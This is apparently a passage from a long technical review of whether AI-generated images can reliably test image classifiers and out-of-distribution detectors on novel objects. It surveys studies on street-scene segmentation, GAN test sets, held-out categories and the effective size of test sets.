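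They then trained a network to tell the generated pictures from the real ones, and it did so almost perfectly. A perfect separator exists exactly when the two sources never produce the same picture. Near-perfect separation on a finite sample suggests, but doesn't prove, that these generators can produce few, if any, of the real photographs. It doesn't matter for the theorem whether the network relied on traces left by the generators or on something like file compression, because a classifier could use any difference.

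To show that a classifier can do well on generated pictures and fail on real ones, researchers deliberately trained one on generated pictures with correct labels and real photographs with reversed labels. Its error was up to 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on real ones. A network could do this by learning to recognise generated pictures and reversing its answer on everything else. If the two kinds of picture overlapped much, the contradictory labels would have made this impossible.

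Odunlami and colleagues say that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. Training it required real photographs with wrong labels, which nobody would supply by accident. Milder cases do occur. Khan and colleagues' ResNet-50 became much worse at classifying photographs, although nobody had tried to cause this.

The last experiment is more encouraging. It trained 90 networks of 14 types on generated pictures alone, with the usual correct labels, and measured each network's error on new generated pictures and on real photographs. The two errors were closely related, so a network that did badly on generated pictures usually did badly on real ones too. Of the four generators, Qwen-Image had the highest correlation, about 0.96 (r² = 0.92).

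That is much better than the theorems require, and Odunlami and colleagues don't know why it happens. Coverage can't explain it if the generators cover so little, so they attribute it to the general tendencies of neural networks. I'm more cautious about the figure because a network's error on real images could still be several times its error on generated ones. The 90 networks also ranged from very simple designs to modern ones, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A developer choosing between three good networks would be comparing much smaller differences.

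### Can older bounds do better?

Researchers in *domain adaptation*, the study of classifiers that learn from one source of data and then work on another, have looked for guarantees of this kind for years. The best-known one comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for the size of the sample, and taking generated pictures as the first source, it is:

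real error ≤ generated error + d ÷ 2 + λ

Here λ is the lowest total error on both sources that any single classifier in the family under consideration can achieve. The divergence d ranges from 0 to 2 and measures how well disagreements between two classifiers in that family can separate the sources.

In the shoe example, suppose the family contains only classifiers with a single cut-off, such as "boot above 0.6". With 50 real and 50 generated values, any stretch of the line contains almost equal numbers of each, so d ÷ 2 is 0.02. A cut-off at 0.5 classifies every value correctly, so λ is 0. Every classifier in this family therefore has a real error at most 0.02 above its generated error. The guarantee doesn't cover the alternating classifier because it isn't in the family. If we add it and other equally flexible classifiers, d ÷ 2 rises to 1 and the bound becomes useless.

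Deep networks are in the flexible group. If a network of the same family can correctly identify 99% of real pictures and 99% of generated ones, d ÷ 2 is at least 0.98. A classifier with no errors on generated pictures could then be wrong on 98% of real ones and still satisfy the bound.

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, use a bound on the gap between any fixed classifier's error rates on real and generated images. The gap can't exceed the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of images. The same separator shows that this distance is also at least 0.98. Kua and Song can estimate the distance only from below, by looking for the classifier with the largest gap, so their method can show that generated images are far from real ones but can't show that they are close.

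A few real labelled examples can help. In *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) combine them with generated data. They divide the input space into areas, each around a real example, and within each area compare the classifier's loss on the real example with its loss on the generated ones. They then select the generated examples that give the highest lower bound on the true error.

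The method was tested on simulated data and on tables of personal and financial records, using 500 real records for each table. For a decision tree on bank marketing records, the true error was 9.4%. The error measured directly on generated data was 24.3%, while the method's estimate was 8.9%. For one classifier on census records, the error measured directly on generated data exactly matched the true error. The test was generous, because the generator had been trained on the same large set of real records used to compute the true error.

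Their guarantee can also show only that a classifier makes at least a certain number of errors, whereas a developer who wants to deploy it safely needs an upper bound. The method gives no useful bound for the alternating classifier, which makes no errors on generated pictures. Using the method on tandems would also require photographs of real ones.

### What carries over to a probe

Odunlami and colleagues studied training on generated pictures of known categories, but their argument about uncovered pictures doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained, so it also applies to one trained on photographs and tested on generated tandems. Such a classifier could give every generated tandem a confidence of 0.4 and every real one 0.99, or the other way round. Whether or not a probe with generated tandems finds confident errors, its result isn't guaranteed to hold for real ones.

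The assumption about correct labels is easier to meet in one respect, because the known labels "cyclist", "pedestrian" and "car" are all wrong for any picture of a tandem. The generator therefore can't blur the line between right and wrong known labels. But the assumption still fails if a picture meant to show a tandem doesn't show one.

The correlation is harder to apply to unseen categories. Those 90 networks had learned to tell cats from bears, and what they learned about ears and fur was useful on both generated and real images. A classifier probed with tandems has learned nothing about them, so its confidence depends on features it learned for other purposes. A generator may draw some of these features well and others badly. The networks had also learned from generated images, while the classifier in a probe has usually learned from photographs.

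The correlation could still hold if the generator draws the decisive features well. The cat and bear experiment can't show whether it holds, because every picture belonged to a category the networks had been trained on.

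## How closely do results on generated and real novel objects agree in practice?

The most direct evidence comes from a study of street scenes, *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023). It used a generator to add objects such as bathtubs, penguins and refrigerators to photographs of streets, then compared how 40 models responded to these objects and to real ones that don't belong on a road.

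The models perform *semantic segmentation*, meaning they label every pixel of a picture instead of the picture as a whole. All 40 learned only from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with 19 labels, including "road", "car" and "rider". For each pixel, a model computes softmax probabilities over those labels, so it has to give every pixel of the bathtub one of the 19.

### Bathtubs and penguins in the street

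To add an object, a program picks a random square in the lower part of a Cityscapes photograph and fills it with noise. Stable Diffusion turns the noise into the object named in a prompt, guided by a strip of the surrounding photograph. A second round of noising and denoising hides the seams, and another network outlines the object so that the researchers know which pixels are new. Repeating this for 42 kinds of object automatically produced 23,040 pictures. Loiseau and colleagues also selected 656 of them by hand for realism, leaving out pictures with badly mismatched colours or incomplete objects, such as an animal's head with no body.

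The real pictures came from RoadAnomaly21, a set of photographs for testing whether models notice unexpected objects. Loiseau and colleagues chose it because its objects are about as large in the picture as the generated ones. They didn't match the kinds of object, so a generated zebra has no real zebra to compare it with. This makes the test looser than a matched comparison, which would use the same unseen category for both the real and generated images.

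Their first measure was *entropy*, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over the labels. It is the sum of −p × ln(p) over all labels, where p is a label's probability. If one label has all the probability, the entropy is 0. The invented probabilities for the tandem, 0.046, 0.926 and 0.028, have an entropy of 0.31, while an even three-way split has an entropy of 1.10.

Across the 40 models, entropy on the generated objects correlated at 0.94 with entropy on the real ones, whether the researchers used all the pictures or only the hand-picked ones. The models with the most uncertain predictions for generated penguins generally also had the most uncertain predictions for real obstacles.

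That is a strong result, but average entropy does not directly measure how often a model makes confident errors. A model that is mildly unsure about every object can have the same average entropy as one that is very unsure about half of them and certain about the rest, but only the second makes confident errors.

Some models may also have higher entropy than others on everything, including roads and cars. That alone would make their entropies on generated and real objects correlate, even if the generated penguins were nothing like real obstacles. One could check this by correlating the models' entropy on ordinary cars with their entropy on real anomalies, but Loiseau and colleagues don't report that result.

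The researchers also evaluated each model as a pixel-by-pixel out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, using four standard measures, including AUROC and FPR95. The correlation between generated and real results was consistently around 0.8 with the hand-picked pictures. It was weaker with all 23,040 pictures, though they still consider it acceptable.

The background may explain part of the drop from 0.94. A detection measure compares the object's pixels with the rest of the scene, which in the generated pictures is an ordinary Cityscapes street. In RoadAnomaly21 the scenery is unfamiliar too, and Loiseau and colleagues note that the weaker models already handle it poorly. A model can therefore score badly on the real pictures because it assigns high uncertainty to the road, even if it responds correctly to the object.

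If scores on generated and real novel objects have a correlation of 0.8 and both follow bell curves, the generated test would put two randomly chosen models in the same order as the real test about 80% of the time. That falls to about 68% for two models whose generated scores are only half a standard deviation apart. The lower figure is probably more relevant to developers, since the models on a shortlist tend to have similar scores.

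As with the 90 networks trained on cats and bears, the wide range of models, from the small MobileNetV3 to large transformers, probably raised the correlation. Eight of the 40 models are versions of one design, SegFormer, so the 40 results aren't all independent. All 40 models were also trained on the same data, and models trained on images of other streets might behave differently.

A few of the 42 objects are also questionable. The list includes "baby" and "graffiti", but Cityscapes has labels for people and walls. A model that confidently labels a baby "person" is correct, but the test would count this against it.

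### A check with generated cars

Loiseau and colleagues also inpainted cars, a class all the models were trained on, to test whether inpainting itself was making the models uncertain. The models responded to generated cars much as they did to real cars, and very differently from how they responded to generated novel objects. So inpainting can't be the main reason for their uncertainty about novel objects such as penguins.

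The searches with GANs lacked this kind of control. It is still a fairly easy test for the generator, because Stable Diffusion learned from a huge number of pictures and can presumably draw cars well. It may be worse at drawing details such as the second saddle of a tandem. The control also can't show whether a generated object has the particular features that would lead a model to confidently mislabel a real one.

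### Weather, and a GAN

The same researchers ran a larger comparison covering changes in weather and country. They trained an add-on that makes Stable Diffusion follow the layout of a Cityscapes scene, then prompted it for the same street at night, in snow or in India. The layout provides the correct label for every pixel, so they could measure how well each model's labelled areas overlapped with the correct ones. For real pictures, they used two existing collections, one of bad weather and darkness and the other of Indian roads.

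They also tried other ways of producing the pictures. SDXL is a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and TSIT is a GAN that turns one picture into another. The table gives the correlation, across models, between scores on generated and on real pictures:

| Source of test pictures | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
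| SDXL | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| TSIT (GAN) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Fog simulator based on physics | – | – | – | 0.82 | – |

The GAN did almost as well as the diffusion models, but it had learned from real pictures of bad weather, which the test is supposed to replace. The diffusion models needed only a prompt. This part of the study is also about known objects in unusual conditions, where one of the labels is correct. The images of penguins and bathtubs came from a diffusion model, so the 0.94 and the 0.8 aren't evidence that GANs work for unseen categories.

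Loiseau and colleagues compared these results with a simpler baseline, ranking the models by their scores on ordinary Cityscapes photographs. At night, scores on generated pictures had more than twice the correlation with real results that scores on ordinary photographs had. In fog, the ordinary photographs reached a correlation of 0.78, slightly better than pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Generated pictures seem to help mainly when the new conditions are very different from the old ones. This is encouraging for tests on novel objects, but those tests would need a similar baseline to show that generated pictures help.

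Measured by FID, Loiseau and colleagues' GAN-generated night scenes were less similar to real night photographs (254.2) than untouched daytime photographs were (236.5). A developer who chose test images by FID would therefore have rejected the GAN's images and tested night driving with daytime photographs. Loiseau and colleagues attribute the high values to differences in street layout between the collections.

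Correlations for single categories varied much more. For cars they ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 across the five conditions. For bicycles the correlation was 0.73 in rain but −0.16 in India, and for buses at night it was 0.32. Loiseau and colleagues point out that bicycles and buses are rare in those pictures, so these low figures may be partly noise. Still, a developer who wants to know about tandems needs a result for that one category. The 0.8 for novel objects pools 42 kinds, and agreement on any one of them could be much better or much worse.

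### The right order at the wrong level

Because correlation ignores levels, even a perfect one can mislead a developer who has a fixed limit on errors. Take five invented models and their confident-error rates on an unseen category:

| Model | Generated pictures | Real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 35% |
| B | 10% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 50% |
| D | 30% | 60% |
| E | 45% | 75% |

The correlation is exactly 1, and every real rate is 30 points higher than the generated one. The generated test correctly identifies A as the best of the five models. But someone who will deploy any model with a rate of at most 10% would approve both A and B, and their rates on the road would be between 30% and 40%.

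The evidence suggests that both the size and the sign of the gap vary between generators and between objects. A developer therefore couldn't reliably correct later results by measuring the 30-point gap with real photographs for a few of the models and subtracting it.

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues used GANs to build test sets of unfamiliar images. They added two terms to the GAN's training objective. One rewards images that look like the training photographs, and the other rewards images on which a group of trained classifiers disagree, which suggests that no known label fits. They then kept only the images whose level of disagreement fell within a chosen range.

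Several detectors were tested on the generated images and on existing collections of real unfamiliar images. The table shows the AUROC of the simplest detector, softmax confidence, for six classifiers trained on ImageNet. The first four are vision transformers (ViT) and the last two are older convolutional networks.

| Classifier | GAN pictures | ImageNet-O | OpenImage-O | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
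| ViT-L/16 | 0.826 | 0.907 | 0.933 | 0.641 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.801 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 0.566 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.757 | 0.821 | 0.908 | 0.598 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.742 | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.534 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 0.553 | 0.546 | 0.595 | 0.521 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.534 | 0.528 | 0.582 | 0.513 |

The six models rank in the same order on the GAN images as on ImageNet-O. On the other two real datasets, ViT-L/32 and ViT-B/16 swap places. The agreement is good, but much of it comes from the wide gap between the transformers and the older networks, which would show up in almost any test.

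The scores themselves agree less well. ViT-B/32 scores 0.742 on the GAN pictures, 0.854 on OpenImage-O and 0.534 on Species, so the generated test underestimates performance on one real collection and greatly overestimates it on another. The real collections differ from each other by even more, so it is unclear how well any of them represents the objects a classifier will meet. The band of disagreement that Mukhoti and colleagues chose probably also affects the GAN score, since a different band would have kept easier or harder pictures.

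Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that evaluating a detector might not require real unfamiliar images. Their results support this for ranking very different classifiers. But the GAN pictures show unrecognisable jumbles of patches from known objects, so no photograph of the same thing exists. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar test image needn't show a real object, as long as it looks similar to the training data but has a different meaning. Such images may be enough for comparing detectors, but a developer can't use them to find out whether a classifier will call a tandem a car.

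Rendered pictures can also be too hard. In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of pictures to models that handle both text and images, and asked which objects appear in both pictures. Of the more than 10,000 examples, 45% use photographs and 55% use scenes from a video-game engine. The models generally did worse on the rendered scenes, although the gap was small for the weaker models. Ross and colleagues suggest that the cause is unusual backgrounds and sizes, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control, or a general difference from the models' training data. The study is weak evidence about unseen categories, because the objects are everyday ones and a graphics program drew the rendered scenes, but it does show that a difference in scenery alone can shift scores.

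Tests on tabular data have had similar problems. According to *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023), treating a single generated dataset as real gives biased and unstable estimates of a model's error, and changing the size of the generated set can greatly affect which model looks best. Hoang Thanh and colleagues cite a paper on choosing models with generated data, *Synthetic data for model selection* by Shoshan and colleagues.

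Generated pictures can also help correct how confident a model is, at least for known objects. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Developers can improve calibration by dividing all of a model's scores by a constant, which makes it less confident if the constant is above 1. Loiseau and colleagues chose these constants using generated weather pictures and then checked the calibration on real ones. It improved for 90% to 100% of the models in the four kinds of bad weather and darkness, and for 72.5% on Indian roads. Constants chosen on real pictures worked better still. For a novel object such as a tandem, every known label is wrong, so there are no correct answers from which to set the constant.

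Loiseau and colleagues report that their pictures of generated objects are now included in the BRAVO challenge, a competition for segmentation models described in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024). Vu worked on both projects, so the inclusion is not an independent endorsement. A competition also mostly needs to rank models fairly, and the pictures seem best suited to that.

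### A case with no correlation

Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, found that results on generated and real images can be unrelated. They trained an ordinary GAN on familiar categories and kept its *discriminator*, the network that learned to tell the GAN's pictures from real ones. They then used it to detect unfamiliar objects.

A discriminator changes throughout training, so researchers have to choose which version to keep. Kong and Ramanan found no correlation between a version's performance on generated pictures and its performance on real pictures of unseen categories. They tested saved versions on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, leaving some categories out of training to serve as the unseen ones, and the result was the same on all three datasets. The generated pictures were also much easier to reject than the real unseen categories, so here the test on generated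 pictures overestimated how well the discriminator would reject real novel objects.

Choosing a version of the detector with the help of some real unfamiliar images worked very well. On CIFAR-10, the chosen detector had an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.757 for softmax confidence. The real images didn't have to closely resemble the ones in the final test. In an experiment on street scenes, ten photographs were enough to choose settings that also worked well on 500 others.

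Three differences help explain why generated pictures failed here when they worked for Loiseau and colleagues. First, this GAN was imitating the familiar categories. A discriminator trained without any 8s may reject a slightly malformed 3 but still accept a perfectly formed 8. Second, the discriminator had been trained to spot this same GAN's output, so testing it on that output was not an independent check. Third, the candidates were successive versions of the same network, whereas the 40 street models had many different designs and sizes. The third difference should worry developers, because they routinely choose between versions of one network.

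Neither these researchers nor those who ran the earlier GAN searches report testing one classifier on both photographs and random GAN pictures of the same unseen category.

### Training on generated pictures

Developers also use generated pictures in training, as examples of unfamiliar objects that the classifier should give low confidence. People can easily mistake good results from this training for evidence that generated pictures make good tests.

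Early results with GANs were modest. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained a classifier alongside a GAN that tried to draw pictures near the boundaries of the known categories. They then trained the same classifier further on a large, varied collection of real pictures, and tested each version on other kinds of unfamiliar image:

| Familiar pictures | AUROC, ordinary training | With GAN pictures | With GAN pictures, then real ones |
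|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.672 | 0.693 | 0.779 |

The real pictures helped far more than the GAN's. The classifier in the last column was trained on both kinds, so that column doesn't isolate the effect of real pictures, but the GAN's pictures can't have contributed much to the gain.

Lack of variety is a likely cause. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) tried a similar GAN on a toy problem where each picture is replaced by a point on a flat plane and the two known categories are round clusters. The GAN was supposed to surround the clusters with unfamiliar points, but even after a lot of tuning it covered only parts of their edges. Categories of photographs have far more edge to cover.

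Pictures generated by diffusion models have been more useful for training than those from an older GAN method. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes features of familiar pictures that lie close to the boundary between two labels, pushes them across it, and uses a diffusion model to turn the result into training pictures. It tests the trained classifiers on several collections of real images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the average AUROC was 0.765 for ordinary softmax confidence, 0.692 for the GAN method and 0.974 for BOOD. With 100 ImageNet categories, the figures were 0.900, 0.670 and 0.924. Compared with softmax confidence, the GAN pictures lowered AUROC in both cases, while the diffusion pictures raised it by 0.209 with CIFAR-100 and 0.024 with ImageNet.

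*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that gradually replaces the main object in an image with things from its surroundings, replacing a panda with bamboo, for example. Training on the generated images also improved detection of real unfamiliar ones.

Generated images must meet a stricter standard for testing a classifier than for training one. A training image only has to improve the classifier, and testing on real images can show whether it did. It needn't look like anything that exists, and Liao and colleagues even count it as an advantage that some of their images show things no camera could capture. A test image has to get the same response from the classifier as the real object would, or the result is misleading.

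Loiseau and colleagues saw this difference when they used the same pictures for testing and training. Hand-picking the pictures improved the agreement between generated and real tests. Using them to train a detector raised its AUROC on real anomalies from 0.956 to 0.972 with the hand-picked pictures and to 0.973 with all of them, so including the malformed animals did no harm. Pasting in objects cut out of ordinary photographs looks much less realistic but worked slightly better for training, at 0.978.

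Even when used for training, generated examples may be weakest where the unfamiliar material is close to the familiar. The clearest comparison comes from text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) trained one detector on unfamiliar text written by a language model and another on real text from the same source as the test. Both distinguished mathematics problems and computer code from online comments almost perfectly. But when the familiar text was about one kind of harmful behaviour and the unfamiliar text was about others, the FPR95 was 22% with real examples and 56% with generated ones. The detector trained on real examples had an unusual advantage, since developers rarely have examples of exactly what their detector will meet. The harder test is still probably the more relevant one for novel objects that resemble known ones,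 as a tandem resembles a bicycle.

Using generated pictures for training also makes them less useful for testing. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on noisy versions of ordinary pictures, and it quickly memorised the noise without getting better at detecting other unfamiliar images. A classifier trained on one generator's tandems could learn that generator's smooth textures in the same way. It would then give low confidence to every new tandem from that generator, but might still classify a real one as a car.

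## Can tests on a few held-out categories speak for objects nobody has thought of?

Even if a classifier treated generated tandems exactly like photographs of tandems, the developer would know how it handles tandems, but not how it handles a rickshaw or a delivery robot. A GAN produces the kinds of object in its training pictures, and a text-prompted model produces what someone thought to ask for. Even the 42 objects that Loiseau and colleagues added to street scenes reflect only one team's idea of what doesn't belong on a road. Photographs have the same limitation, since someone has to decide which ones to collect.

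That decision can make the same detector look good or bad. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2023) tested a network that labels scenes, such as "bedroom" or "campsite". When softmax confidence was the detection score, the FPR95 (the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted as familiar) was 22% on house numbers and 87% on ImageNet's photographs of objects. For OODL, which trains a separate small classifier on the network's internal features, the FPR95 was 0.4% on house numbers and 81% on the ImageNet photographs. OODL was the best of six methods on house numbers, but detectors based on the network's raw scores beat it on the test sets the researchers had sorted by hand.

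A strong modern classifier varies just as much. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested one called EVA02-L, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels, against 14 existing collections of unfamiliar pictures and a new one of their own. Some of the results were:

| Test set | Unfamiliar pictures | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | 5.8% |
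| NINCO | 64 hand-checked categories | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-O | Pictures that an older network labelled confidently | 18.0% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 40.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 522 categories found inside ImageNet itself | 65.0% |

Each figure comes from whichever of 21 detectors did best on that test set. A developer has to choose a detector before knowing which novel objects will appear, so these figures are optimistic.

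### Known objects among the unfamiliar ones

Some of this spread comes from mistakes in the test sets. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports a check of 400 random pictures from each of the common sets, many of which contained an object with an ImageNet label. These made up 59.5% of the pictures from Places, a collection of scenes, 57.0% from Species and 20.2% from ImageNet-O, but only 4.9% from OpenImage-O. Some categories overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other pictures happen to include a known object. Pictures of table knives, for example, often include a plate, and "plate" is an ImageNet label.

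Good classifiers lose marks on these pictures. One photograph of a flying fox has oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which counted as an error, while a ResNet-50 wrongly answered "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for rejecting the picture. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used only the Species pictures that had passed inspection, EVA02-L's FPR95 fell from 40.2% to 15.1%. The same problem may partly explain the low scores on Species in Mukhoti and colleagues' comparison with GAN pictures.

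Generated pictures can have this fault too. An image generator asked for a tandem on a city street will probably add some parked cars, and a classifier that answers "car" would then be correct.

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked each of the 5,879 pictures in their NINCO dataset to make sure it contained no ImageNet objects. The results still varied widely between categories. With a vision transformer and the Mahalanobis detector, the FPR95 was 3% for French fries, 84% for donuts and 98% for Galápagos fur seals. The network confused the donuts with bagels and the fur seals with sea lions. The average over all 64 categories was 27.5%, but a developer who had tested only French fries would have expected about 3%.

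That average also depends on which 64 categories the researchers picked. They say they didn't choose them at random because "there is no way to randomly sample" the concepts that might occur at test time.

### Categories that nobody chose

Fi-ImageNet-1k comes closer to a collection of objects that nobody thought of. ImageNet's creators searched the web for pictures of each label and had people check them, but some pictures of other things got through. A recent effort to relabel the 50,000 validation pictures left 2,597 without any ImageNet label. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these, using reverse image search, a description from an AI model and the most similar ImageNet categories. A third joined when they disagreed.

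The annotators accepted 655 pictures from 522 categories. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Another 962 pictures contained an ImageNet object, and 980 remained ambiguous, so even trained annotators with this help often couldn't tell whether a picture showed an unseen category.

Every combination of model and detector had an FPR95 of at least 51%. The lowest figures came from a model that compares pictures with text, while the best ordinary classifier had an FPR95 of 64.4%. For EVA02-L, the new set was 3.8 times as hard as NINCO.

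These categories got into ImageNet by accident, so they don't reflect a researcher's idea of what a novel object looks like. But they aren't a random sample of novel objects. People had already approved each picture as an example of some ImageNet label, which favors objects that closely resemble known ones. EVA02-L's 65% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would accept novel objects that happened to pass a camera. It is better evidence about how detectors handle close lookalikes, such as a tandem bicycle shown to a classifier trained to recognize cyclists.

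Rozumnyi and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to measuring how much worse detection gets when nobody thinks of the right object. They gave a list of extra labels to eight models that compare pictures with text, and flagged a picture if it matched the extra labels better than the known ones. To write the list, they asked a language model for 20 close relatives of every ImageNet label, which produced about 19,600 names. The average FPR95 was 58.6% with this list and 13.8% with the 522 correct names.

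They conclude that the models can tell these objects apart and that the missing names are the bottleneck. The comparison probably overstates this, because the correct list is also much shorter, and each extra name is another label that a familiar picture could wrongly match. Adding more names from the language model eventually made the results slightly worse. Still, nearly 20,000 guesses aimed at lookalikes performed far worse than the correct 522 names, and a developer writing prompts for a probe has to make the same kind of guess.

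### Near and synthetic tests on the same classifiers

Most test sets differ in several ways at once, including their cameras and backgrounds, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the categories. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) controls for much of this. Its 3.1 million pictures show 444 kinds of small object falling through an industrial sorting machine, with a different physical object in each picture and the same blue background throughout.

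They trained classifiers on four food-sorting tasks, such as telling 12 varieties of wheat apart, and tested 22 detectors on four groups of unfamiliar pictures. "Near" pictures show other foods, and "far" ones show things like glass and stones. "Extreme" pictures come from unrelated collections such as ImageNet. "Synthetic" ones imitate camera failures, corrupted data and transmission errors, so they are not generated pictures of new objects. The table gives the average FPR95 for five of the detectors:

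| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| OpenMax | 44.1% | 36.4% | 20.1% | 27.3% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 32.4% | 15.9% | 14.1% |
| ATS | 66.3% | 48.9% | 0.8% | 13.1% |
| Softmax confidence | 68.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 62.4% |

GRAM, which checks whether activity in the network's layers has its usual pattern, almost never accepted a synthetic picture but accepted more than a third of the unfamiliar foods. Softmax confidence accepted the two at close to the same rate, so no fixed correction would convert every detector's result on synthetic pictures into its result on unfamiliar foods. The ranking of detectors also changes, since ATS, which adjusts softmax confidence using the same kind of layer activity, came second of 22 on synthetic pictures and eighteenth on unfamiliar foods.

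Synthetic tests can be harder, though. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that ViM, which combines internal features with the label scores, did fairly well on NINCO with one vision transformer, at 32.6%. But it accepted as familiar every plain white picture, which a broken camera could easily produce.

Developers who want to test on near categories, which are the hard ones, can't always tell which categories are near for a network. In the almond-sorting task, GRAM accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts, though Krumpl and colleagues regard both as easy for a person to tell from almonds.

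A more systematic approach is to measure each category's distance from the known ones and report results at every distance. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used CLIP's features to divide ImageNet's larger collection of about 21,000 categories into eight levels, according to how much they differ in meaning from the usual 1,000. For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the closest level to the furthest. A single average over all eight levels would mostly depend on how many pictures came from each.

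Long and colleagues repeated the test with pictures from SDXL-Turbo, a fast text-to-image model. For softmax confidence, AUROC rose by 5.6 points per level on the photographs and by only 2.3 on the generated pictures. The levels for the generated pictures came from the prompts and may not match those for the photographs, so the slopes are only roughly comparable. They also found that some detectors treated a strong visual style, such as papercut, as unfamiliar in itself. Asking a generator for more variety can therefore make a test easier without adding a new kind of object.

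### Leaving out known categories

A developer who has no pictures of novel objects can use known categories as stand-ins. In *leave-classes-out* testing, the developer removes a few categories from the training data, trains a new network on the rest, and tests it on the removed pictures. Repeating this with different categories shows how much the result depends on which categories are removed.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, used the same idea to choose a detector's settings. Researchers normally tune these on a collection of unfamiliar pictures, but Mondal and colleagues show that changing the collection can change which detector performs best. For ImageNet, they instead left out between 50 and 300 of the 1,000 categories, drawing five random sets for each number, and trained a network for each draw. They chose the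 settings that, on average, best separated pictures of the left-out categories from familiar ones, then applied those settings to the original network, trained on all 1,000 categories.

They compared tuning on left-out categories with tuning on random noise and on slightly altered familiar pictures, across 27 combinations of network and test set. For PLF, a detector with seven settings, leaving out categories gave the best AUROC in 22 of the 27. For VRA, which has three settings, it was best in 17. The advantage mostly disappeared for detectors with one setting, and for one of these, ASH, it was best in only 4. A detector with many settings can adapt too closely to noise, which probably explains the difference.

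Tuning on real unfamiliar photographs was sometimes better and sometimes worse. With PLF on ImageNet, leaving out categories raised the average AUROC on near test sets from 0.768 to 0.781 but lowered it on far ones from 0.953 to 0.919. That makes sense if left-out categories resemble the remaining ones more than a typical novel object does.

These experiments tested whether the tuned detectors work. To estimate an error rate, a developer also needs the rate on left-out categories to predict the rate on new ones. This requires the left-out and future categories to be *exchangeable*, as if someone had shuffled them all into one deck and dealt the test categories from the top.

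*How many faces can be recognized?* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2016) explains why exchangeability is necessary in a related problem, predicting how accurate a classifier will be once it has to learn more categories. Without it, the tested categories could all be easy to tell apart and the new ones nearly identical, or the reverse, so the test results wouldn't put any bounds on the later accuracy. The assumption fails, according to the paper, when categories form a hierarchy or when some are far more common than others, and both are true of objects on a road.

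Label lists are also a biased source of test categories. A category is listed because people had a name for it and could find plenty of pictures, while an object nobody thought of is likely to be rare, new or hard to name. A driving system with only "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car" has a more basic problem, because it allows just three tests that leave out one label. Removing "cyclist" also changes the network a great deal, since the remaining labels can be told apart without learning about bicycles, but removing 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels changes a network much less.

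A developer can get closer to exchangeable categories by collecting them where the classifier will work. Fi-ImageNet-1k suggests a method, in which someone goes through pictures from the system's own cameras and keeps those that fit no label, rather than listing novel objects. This covers the objects that now turn up on the roads those cameras film, but not ones that appear later or elsewhere.

### What 1,000 pictures of 20 things are worth

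Even if the categories are drawn at random, a large test can contain little information. If a classifier confidently calls one tandem a cyclist, it will probably do the same to the next tandem, so the second picture adds less information than the first. The *within-category correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly errors cluster within categories. When ρ is 0, two pictures of tandems are no more likely to share a result than a picture of a tandem and one of a rickshaw. When it is 1, the classifier gets all the pictures in a category right or all of them wrong.

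With m pictures in each category, the number of independent pictures that would carry the same information is:

effective number = total pictures ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Take 20 categories with 50 pictures each and a ρ of 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 1,000 pictures are worth about 64 independent ones. Other ways of building the test give:

| Categories | Pictures of each | Total pictures | Effective number |
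|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 66 |
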